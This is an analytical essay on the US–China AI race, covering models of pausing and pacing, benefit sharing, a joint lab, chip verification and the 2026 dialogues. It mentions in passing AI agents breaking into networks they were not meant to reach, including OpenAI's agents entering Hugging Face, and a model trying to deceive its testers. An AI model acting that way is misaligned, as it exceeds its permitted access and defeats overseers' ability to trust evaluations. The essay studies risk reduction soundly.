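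The model has only two players, so it doesn't cover what happens when a third refuses to pause. A 2020 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite counted 72 AGI research programs in 37 countries. Few could compete with the leading American or Chinese companies, but a long pause would give some time to catch up. If developers disagree about the danger, the least cautious one may decide the outcome for everyone. Roussel and colleagues themselves expect that more players would make a pause harder.

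Treating the choice as all-or-nothing hides the incentive to make small cuts to safety. Take two level states with C = 2, W = 1 and σ = 0.1. If its rival pauses, a state gets 0.50 by pausing and 0.45 by racing. But it would get 0.53 by cutting its safety slightly, to 0.95, so it would break a promise to take every precaution even though it would keep a promise not to race. C would have to be above about 2.9 to deter that cut, and 4 to deter even the smallest cuts. An agreement therefore needs monitoring that can detect small violations as well as an all-out sprint, unless both sides are much more frightened than Roussel and colleagues' thresholds suggest.

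### Restraint when rivals can respond

Abraham and colleagues also consider a more realistic case, in which countries choose repeatedly until one of them builds AGI. A country that secretly accelerates improves its odds only until its rival notices and does the same. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in that time, the country gains little and gives up the benefits both were getting from careful development. If the chance is 80 percent, cheating is much more tempting. Agreements should therefore be easier to keep while AGI still seems some way off. Root, however, finds that repeated play makes the contest less stable, so repetition doesn't always favor restraint.

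In Fudenberg and Koh's September 2026 model, two companies can change speed at any time, and whether restraint lasts depends on both the danger and the pace of safety research. Safety research advances at a steady speed g, a fraction of the fastest speed at which a company can improve its AI. There is no risk while the best AI stays within what researchers know how to make safe. Beyond that, a disaster could end both companies' profits, and the risk may grow as AI moves further ahead. "Pacing" means advancing only as fast as safety research does.

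A company's profits grow at a rate α as its own AI improves and shrink at a smaller rate β as its rival's improves. Let λ be, roughly, the average rate of disaster if both race. Then:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies can't sustain pacing.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, they may race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, endless racing is no longer an equilibrium, and pacing is.

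The lower limit is the extra profit growth both companies get if they race together. If the danger is smaller than that, they prefer racing. The upper limit is higher because a company that slows down alone gives up its growth while its rival keeps improving.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. If safety research speeds up and g rises to 0.9, the limits fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because staying within the safe line now means giving up less growth. A danger of 0.3 would therefore lead to a race when g = 0.5 but rule out an endless race when g = 0.9. This is a strong argument for funding safety research, even if companies would use some of the results to go faster.

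To model hidden capabilities, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each company sees its rival's progress only after a delay, as outsiders do when a laboratory uses a model internally for months before releasing it. Between the lower and upper limits, pacing lasts only if the delay is short enough. Below the lower limit, pacing fails even with no delay, and above the upper limit, it lasts however long the delay is.

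Pacing can work with a longer delay when the danger is greater, so more frightened rivals need less information about each other. For example, if the profit rates are as above, g = 0.5 and the companies discount future profits at a rate of 3, raising a constant λ from 0.75 to 0.9 more than doubles the longest delay at which pacing works.

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China, but governments would find it harder to follow the companies' strategy. In the model, both companies know exactly where the safe line is, and neither has to pay for the research that moves it. Real developers disagree about whether today's systems are already past that line, so two governments that sincerely promised to stay on the safe side could still accuse each other of cheating.

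### What governments and publics believe

Leaders act on their own estimates of C and W, which may be far from the true values. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising. They point to warnings from scientists in 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI safety that October, the Bletchley Park summit, and the safety institutes that several governments then set up.

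Most of that evidence comes from before Donald Trump's second term. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Rendall and colleagues find that his administration has sought "global AI dominance" but shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. Early that year, it targeted probationary federal employees for dismissal, including most of the government's AI staff. An administration that behaves this way probably assumes a high W and a low C, or thinks that loss of control is too unlikely to matter.

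The heads of American AI companies sound more worried. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent or more, while Sam Altman has called it "not zero" and Demis Hassabis "probably non-negligible." Fudenberg and Koh note that Altman, Hassabis and Musk also supported Amodei's September 2026 call to pace frontier AI development. A company that puts the risk at 10 percent and still builds may think that holding back alone would achieve nothing, so its behavior is a poor guide to its C.

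Much of the American public is worried too. The LessWrong post cites a Pew survey from February 2026 in which 63 percent of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and 2 percent said too slowly. In a Yahoo News/YouGov poll from October 2025, 53 percent thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would someday "destroy humanity." Roussel and colleagues cite a poll in which 64 percent said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The Future of Life Institute, where two of Roussel's co-authors work, commissioned that poll and campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

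These polls cover how likely a disaster is or whether development should slow down. They don't directly measure C, which is how much worse a disaster would be than losing to China. The April 2026 poll in which most voters preferred stricter rules even if China took the lead comes closer, but it didn't describe what a Chinese lead might involve.

Chinese officials have said more about the danger than American officials have, at least recently. Xi Jinping has mentioned loss of control in a speech, and the November essay in Qiushi warned of a threat to human survival. But Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investment, and the American Enterprise Institute has cited this as an argument against a moratorium. None of this shows how much Chinese leaders would risk to avoid American dominance.

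The Chinese public seems much more comfortable with AI than the American public does. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 percent of Chinese respondents said that AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent of Americans. But the question was about everyday products, and someone can like a translation app and still fear superintelligence. Public opinion also puts less pressure on leaders in Beijing than on leaders in Washington.

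A difference in beliefs can prevent a pause that one side wants. Abraham et al. and Roussel et al. both assume that the two states see the danger in the same way. Suppose instead that the two are level in the Roussel model, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, but Beijing puts C at 5 while Washington puts it at 1. Washington will race whatever Beijing does. Beijing would join a pause, but it won't pause alone unless its C is above 8.9, so it races too.

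If Washington's C rose to 5 too, each government would need to be only 20 percent sure that the other would hold back. But Beijing would have to know that Washington had changed its mind. If American officials saw a frightening test result and kept it secret, Beijing would still expect them to race and would keep racing itself.

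## Arrangements for sharing gains and limiting risks

Two governments that both prefer restraint may still race because neither can rely on the other. Negotiated agreements can address parts of this problem. Sharing the benefits of AI reduces how much a country loses by coming second. Channels for communicating about incidents and joint safety research make mistakes less likely. Limits that both sides can verify remove the incentive to rush, and jointly owned or neutral data centers make AI less useful to one side as a weapon against the other.

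### How much would the winner have to share?

Armstrong's model gives a rough idea of how large a promised share would have to be. Suppose the winner must give the loser a share x of the prize, and each side cares only about what it gets. If the leader chooses safety s and is ahead by D, the follower can expect xs by staying behind, and (1 − x)(s − D) by cutting its own safety to overtake. The leader can therefore keep its safety as high as

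s = D(1 − x)/(1 − 2x)

With D = 0.2, this gives:

| Loser's share | Highest safety the leader can keep | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.2 | 80% |
| 10% | 0.23 | 78% |
| 25% | 0.3 | 70% |
| 40% | 0.6 | 40% |
| 45% | 1 | 0% |

Token generosity achieves almost nothing. Even when the loser gets a quarter, the winner gets three times as much, so overtaking is still tempting.

The follower also has to believe the promise. Suppose it would keep its own promise if it won, but thinks the leader is only 50 percent likely to do the same. A promised share of 45 percent then lowers the chance of disaster to 66 percent instead of zero. A winner with a decisive strategic advantage would have little reason to keep its promise. The same commitment problem can lead to preventive war.

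Sharing gains early would help, because a country that already has a model's weights and enough chips to run them doesn't need to trust a promise of access later. But that country could also use the model for its military. The winner of the race could share medicines or cheap energy with much less risk, though this would do little to reassure a government whose main fear is domination.

### A joint US–China laboratory

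Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, consider AI disarmament a nonstarter because a country that gives up frontier AI also gives up the cures and wealth it might bring, whereas one that gives up nuclear missiles can spend the money on schools. They also point out that copying a model costs almost nothing, so the leader could end the race at any time by sharing its best one. But it could instead share an inferior version and keep a better one secret.

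One proposed solution is to merge two of the best laboratories, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, into one called OpenSeek. Both governments would put their AI investment into it and make sure that it stayed the best in the world. Each country would have access to everything the laboratory produced, so it would know that it was at the frontier. OpenSeek would train one base model and adapt it into two versions, one for each country's politics and values. The countries would also split inference compute, the chips that run finished models, about equally.

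The equal split would be very hard for Washington to accept. By one 2025 estimate, the United States controls about 75 percent of the world's AI compute and China about 15 percent. If the split covered all the compute the two countries control, each would end up with about 45 percent of the world's total, and the United States would give up about two fifths of what it has.

OpenSeek wouldn't solve the secrecy problem either. Researchers could take home what they learned, and a government could start a hidden project from OpenSeek's latest model. To get ahead, it would need only a modest improvement on work that both countries had paid for. But the hidden project would have to beat a laboratory with most of the money and talent, and other researchers might notice if some of the field's best people stopped turning up.

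Goldstein and Salib regard leaks between the two countries as a benefit, since they keep the rivals level. That is reasonable if the main danger is domination, but less reassuring if the model can help design a pathogen, because either government could train away the safeguards in its own version, and thieves could target staff and computers in both countries. Anthropic's worry about repression also applies, since OpenSeek would give the Chinese security services the world's best AI, in a version adapted to their government's values.

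The proposal's effect on speed is more promising. In Gan's model, companies that publish every finding immediately choose the same pace as they would under a common rule, and a joint laboratory comes close to that. But the laboratory would need to have no serious competitors, because otherwise it would be racing them too, with a very large budget.

### Would a third bloc calm the race or add a runner?

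A deal between the United States and China would leave every other country depending on both. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, propose that mid-sized economies, which they call "bridge powers", build frontier AI together. The group of 29 includes Yoshua Bengio and several Oxford University researchers. They argue that a bridge power acting alone has to choose between dependency and weakness. If it adopts American or Chinese AI, the supplier can cut it off, copy its data or raise the price. If it avoids foreign AI, its economy and army fall behind.

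The case for countries pooling resources is that training a model costs the same for one country as for twenty, although running it costs more as more people use it. Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the leading cluster of chips will cost $20.6 billion. They also find that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. They cite CERN, Europe's shared physics laboratory, and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents for pooling.

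Chips would be the main weakness. The EU plans five "gigafactories" by 2027, each with more than 100,000 AI chips, for a total of more than half a million. Epoch AI's estimates imply that SpaceX's Colossus 2 alone already has the equivalent of nearly 1.2 million H100s, though the gap could be smaller because newer chips may each match several H100s. Abecassis and colleagues don't expect to match American spending. They would look for cheaper methods and specialize in reliable AI for customers such as banks and hospitals.

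A third bloc could make the race more dangerous. In Gan's model, adding a third company makes catastrophe much more likely, but the model assumes that the newcomer is as strong as the others. In Armstrong's model, when all capabilities are public, the danger depends on the gap between the top two competitors, so a bloc that was well behind would not affect the danger until it caught up. The project would then add the most danger if it succeeded.

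A bloc could also calm the race in ways that neither model includes. Countries with their own supplier would have less to fear from whoever won. The bloc's members make some of the machines and chips that both leaders need, so they could offer or withhold these to encourage a limit on the race. They could also supply inspectors whom both sides might accept.

How much danger the bloc added would depend largely on what its members promised at the start. Abecassis and colleagues want it to reach the frontier and then "track or even surpass" it, which would add another competitor to the race. A bloc that promised to stay behind the two leaders, and to obey any limit they both accepted, would add much less danger. Its promise might be easier to believe than one from Washington or Beijing, because many governments would have to agree to break it. But taxpayers might not want to spend tens of billions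 of euros on a project designed to stay in third place.

### Reporting accidents and sharing safety research

An incident channel is useful when an event looks hostile to one side but the other knows it is harmless. Suppose an American AI agent breaks into a Chinese power company's network by mistake, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. If Chinese engineers find the agent, officials might put the chance of a deliberate attack at 60 percent.

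Now suppose an American official calls before the Chinese engineers have found anything. Beijing thinks Washington would make that call 80 percent of the time after an accident and 10 percent of the time after an attack. Its estimate falls to

(0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.16

If an official calls to deny an attack only after Beijing complains, the call gives Beijing almost no evidence of innocence, because a guilty government would deny the attack just as firmly as an innocent one. Officials therefore lose most of the benefit of a channel if they use it only once a crisis has begun.

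Governments have reasons not to call early. They would be admitting a failure and might reveal how the agent got in, which would help anyone who wanted to do the same on purpose. The other side also may not answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from the American defense secretary.

Joint safety research would reduce the danger at its source, and both sides could gain from it even if one did most of the work. Such research could also make restraint easier to sustain, as it does in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

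Deciding what to share is difficult. Anthropic redacted much of METR's report because it thought the evidence could speed up other developers. A detailed test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon is also a partial guide to building one. Accident reports and methods for monitoring agents look safer to share, but even these are not clearly safe, since a technique that makes an AI system follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful to a hacker or an army.

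### Limits that both sides can check

In Gan's model of a race between companies, a common rule reduces risk far more than one company slowing down alone. States have no court to enforce a common rule, so they need to be able to catch violations. Gan discusses verified restraint between countries in a companion paper.

Inspectors may not need to catch every country that cheats. In the earlier example from RAND, a country gains 16 points by accelerating but also exposes itself to an expected harm of c. If c is 10, the country comes out 6 points ahead, so it will cheat on a deal that nobody can check. Suppose inspectors catch a cheating country with probability q before it gets ahead, and its rival then speeds up too. Cheating is then worth 16(1 − q) − 10 points, which is negative if q is above 37.5 percent, even without a further penalty. If c is only 4, inspectors have to catch more than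 75 percent of cheats.

False alarms can also destroy a deal. If monitors have a 5 percent chance each year of wrongly accusing one side of cheating, and any such accusation ends the agreement, the agreement has a 40 percent chance of collapsing within ten years even if nobody cheats. The two sides therefore need a way to investigate an alarm before they act on it.

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe chips that could do some of the checking. Each AI chip would carry a small extra processor inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. This processor could let outsiders verify claims about what the AI chip had done or would do. For example, a government might use it to prove that none of its chips had been used in a training run above an agreed size, without showing anyone its models or data.

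Each side would suspect the other of building in a secret weakness. People have long speculated that America's National Security Agency did this with two encryption standards. Aarne and Petrie suggest several answers:

- **Design it together.** Engineers from both sides would have to justify every choice to the other.
- **Use two processors.** Each side makes its own, and the chip locks if their outputs disagree. If this raised the cost of security from 5 to 10 percent, they don't think it would be fatal to the idea.
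- **Make each other's enclosures.** Each side then has every reason to build one that the other can't open. This wouldn't work for the processor itself, because a side could hide a flaw in it and use that to restrict its rival's chips.

Factories would need watching too. Aarne and Petrie propose cameras, resident inspectors from each major bloc, and random allocation of finished chips to buyers, so that a cheat couldn't arrange to receive its own tampered batch. Inspectors would also take a small random sample of chips apart. If they sample one in a thousand, the chance that they pick at least one of n tampered chips is 1 − 0.999ⁿ:

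| Tampered chips | Chance that inspectors sample at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

Sampling therefore works well against a secret training project, which would need many chips, provided that inspectors can recognize tampering. It is almost useless against someone who wants to steal a model, because a single compromised chip may be enough. Aarne and Petrie expect intelligence agencies and other checks to partly make up for this weakness.

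The scheme has bigger problems outside the factory. Data centers already contain huge numbers of chips without the extra processor, and inspectors would have to register and watch these until they wore out. An agreed size limit would also become looser as algorithms improved. If developers needed half as many chips each year to train the same model, a model that took 10,000 chips today would take 1,250 in three years, and a cluster that small would be much easier to hide. Aarne and Petrie sensibly recommend renegotiating the thresholds regularly, but each renegotiation would give both sides another chance to leave the agreement.

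Monitoring hardware can't show whether a training run is dangerous. Two governments could each prove that they had stayed below a compute limit and still lose control of a model small enough to be legal.

### Neutral and jointly owned data centers

A state has less reason to bomb a data center if it owns a share of the facility. In Snidal's formula with r = 0.5, destroying a data center worth 100 and owned entirely by a rival is worth 0 − 0.5 × (−100) = +50 to the attacker. If the attacker owns half, the same strike is worth −50 − 0.5 × (−50) = −25. If both states staffed the data center, each would also see some of what the computers were doing and be less likely to mistake a hospital's AI for an air force's.

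Building data centers in a neutral country without sharing ownership offers less protection. The Amazon data centers that Iran hit were in other countries, but Iran had no stake in them. A neutral host can also seize the machines or, under pressure from one side, shut the other out. The bridge powers have a similar worry, and Abecassis and colleagues advise them not to rely on computers that are abroad or owned by foreign companies.

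The main weakness of shared data centers is that neither army would move its important work to a building the other could access. The centers could handle safety tests, climate models and drug research, but each country would keep its military AI at home. If only 1 percent of each country's chips were in shared sites, the other 99 percent would look as threatening as before. Shared sites would make a real difference only if they held a large part of both countries' computing, or if chips such as Aarne and Petrie's could show how the computing outside them was being used.

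### Does a deal favor the side that is behind?

A cap on AI capability lets the laggard catch up, as opponents of talks often warn, but an equal limit on both countries' speed preserves the gap. Suppose American models stand at 100 on some scale and Chinese models at 94, and both advance by one point a month. If the two countries agree to stop at 100, China catches up in six months. If they agree to advance by half a point a month instead, the gap stays at six points, and China needs a year rather than six months to reach today's American level, so the American lead lasts longer.

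A limit on AI progress works only if it also covers progress that comes from copying, and if the leader's other advantages don't shrink. Epoch AI's forecasts imply that Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in total computing power will roughly halve between 2026 and 2028. A two-year delay in AI would therefore give Chinese chipmakers time to narrow a very important gap.

Beijing has the opposite complaint, because a speed limit that preserves the American lead also keeps China in second place. Chinese commentators have already accused Amodei of wanting that. The terms that best answer the American objection are therefore the hardest for China to accept. Washington could offer something in return, such as more chips for civilian use under inspection, but it has recently been moving the other way.

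### Pledges by employees and companies

In July 2026, employees of AI companies issued a statement on pacing. Employees can't bind their employers, so the statement did not remove any company's reason to hurry. It could still matter if many signers would refuse to work on a reckless sprint, because rivals would then more readily believe a company's promise to slow down.

On September 29, President Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia as the companies at the White House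 meeting. They agreed to four layers of oversight, with internal and external audits, and the White House was considering making the agreement legally binding.

The Accord does nothing to slow the race, as Gan's results suggest, but it could change how much the companies know about one another. Anthropic promises to match its rivals' precautions only if it has strong evidence that they are all careful. If outside audits raised each of five rivals' chance of providing that evidence from 80 to 95 percent, the chance that all five did so would rise from 33 to 77 percent. For that to happen, the auditors would have to examine the risk of losing control, and the companies would have to let competitors see the results. No Chinese company signed, so Anthropic would still lack evidence about its rivals abroad.

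A binding version would do more, because a company could no longer quietly drop its audits when it fell behind. To serve as a common rule on speed, it would also have to limit how fast companies develop AI.

### The September dialogue and incident channel

Four days before the Accord, Xi Jinping ended a state visit to Washington at which the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for incidents. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) gives the American version. The Chinese State Council published its own, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from ChinaTechNews.com, quotes them together:

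| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| What the channel is for | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

The White House also said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The term doesn't appear in the Chinese text or in the list of outcomes in Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026). The difference may be only a matter of taste, but most researchers use the term for systems far beyond today's, so an official who took the American wording literally might think the channel didn't cover an accident with an ordinary chatbot.

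Neither government has defined an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. This is the most important gap, because the channel would be much more useful if it obliged a government to report an accident before the other side found it. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported that American negotiators had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. Those alerts would cover an AI agent loose in a power grid, but perhaps not a laboratory's discovery that its newest model had tried to deceive its testers.

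The talks are also tied to trade. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports that, according to China's Commerce Ministry, the first AI dialogue took place within the eighth round of trade consultations, shortly before the summit. This gives AI a regular place on the agenda, but a dispute over tariffs could interrupt the AI talks. China broke off nuclear arms control talks in July 2024 because of a separate dispute over American arms sales to Taiwan.

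The two armed forces also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, reported no major breakthroughs at the summit. It quoted Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, who thought working-level and military contacts could make the relationship more durable than friendship between two leaders. He has a point, since officials who already know each other are more likely to call each other.

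These arrangements may lower the risk of a war that starts by mistake, but they don't change what either country would gain by finishing first. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, cautioned against expecting more, writing that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance."

### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, for the third time that year. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centers where Chinese companies rent computing power. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes hand-holding and a brief hug, along with new friction over chips.

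The two governments gave different accounts of what the leaders had said about AI. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to coordinate on safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control." The report doesn't mention any agreement about armed forces. The American account came from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in a television interview the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, quotes him on the understanding in several ways:

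- Humans should be involved "in any military decisions that SI makes."
- AI shouldn't be "autonomous for major military actions."
- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

A promise to keep humans in charge of military AI could be broad enough to cover a drone choosing which truck to hit, or it might require only that a general approve the war. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

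Even the strictest requirement for human approval could mean little in practice. AI-assisted systems reportedly helped rank about 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war with Iran. One officer reviewing every target without a break would have had 86 seconds for each, hardly enough to check much. Outsiders also can't see whether a weapon waits for approval, and a software update could remove that step on the first day of a war.

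The understanding is still worth having if Beijing shares it. In 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the new version would extend the idea to conventional war. It could give both sides a little more time to think in a crisis. Bessent said that it had "nothing to do with competition," and it was probably easy to reach because keeping a human in charge of air strikes doesn't require either side to train AI more slowly.

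The chip restrictions have a much more direct effect on the race. They make it harder for China to catch up, which may leave American companies more room for caution, but they also give Beijing another reason to distrust American intentions. They close off rented computing abroad, removing some of the few data centers in which Chinese and American companies both had a stake. AsiaOne reports that Bessent called an American lead the best defense against dangerous Chinese models, and that China can still buy Nvidia's H200 with a license but has ordered few.

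At the wider meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders that day, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that he warned regulation could hamper innovation. His opposition makes a United Nations treaty unlikely while he is in office, but it doesn't necessarily rule out a deal between him and Xi. The United States and China control about 90 percent of the world's AI compute, by Abecassis and colleagues' figures, so a limit on only those two countries would cover nearly everyone able to build superintelligence soon.

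Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December 2026. Reuters expected the main unresolved issues there to be tariff cuts and the trade truce, which expires on January 10, 2027.
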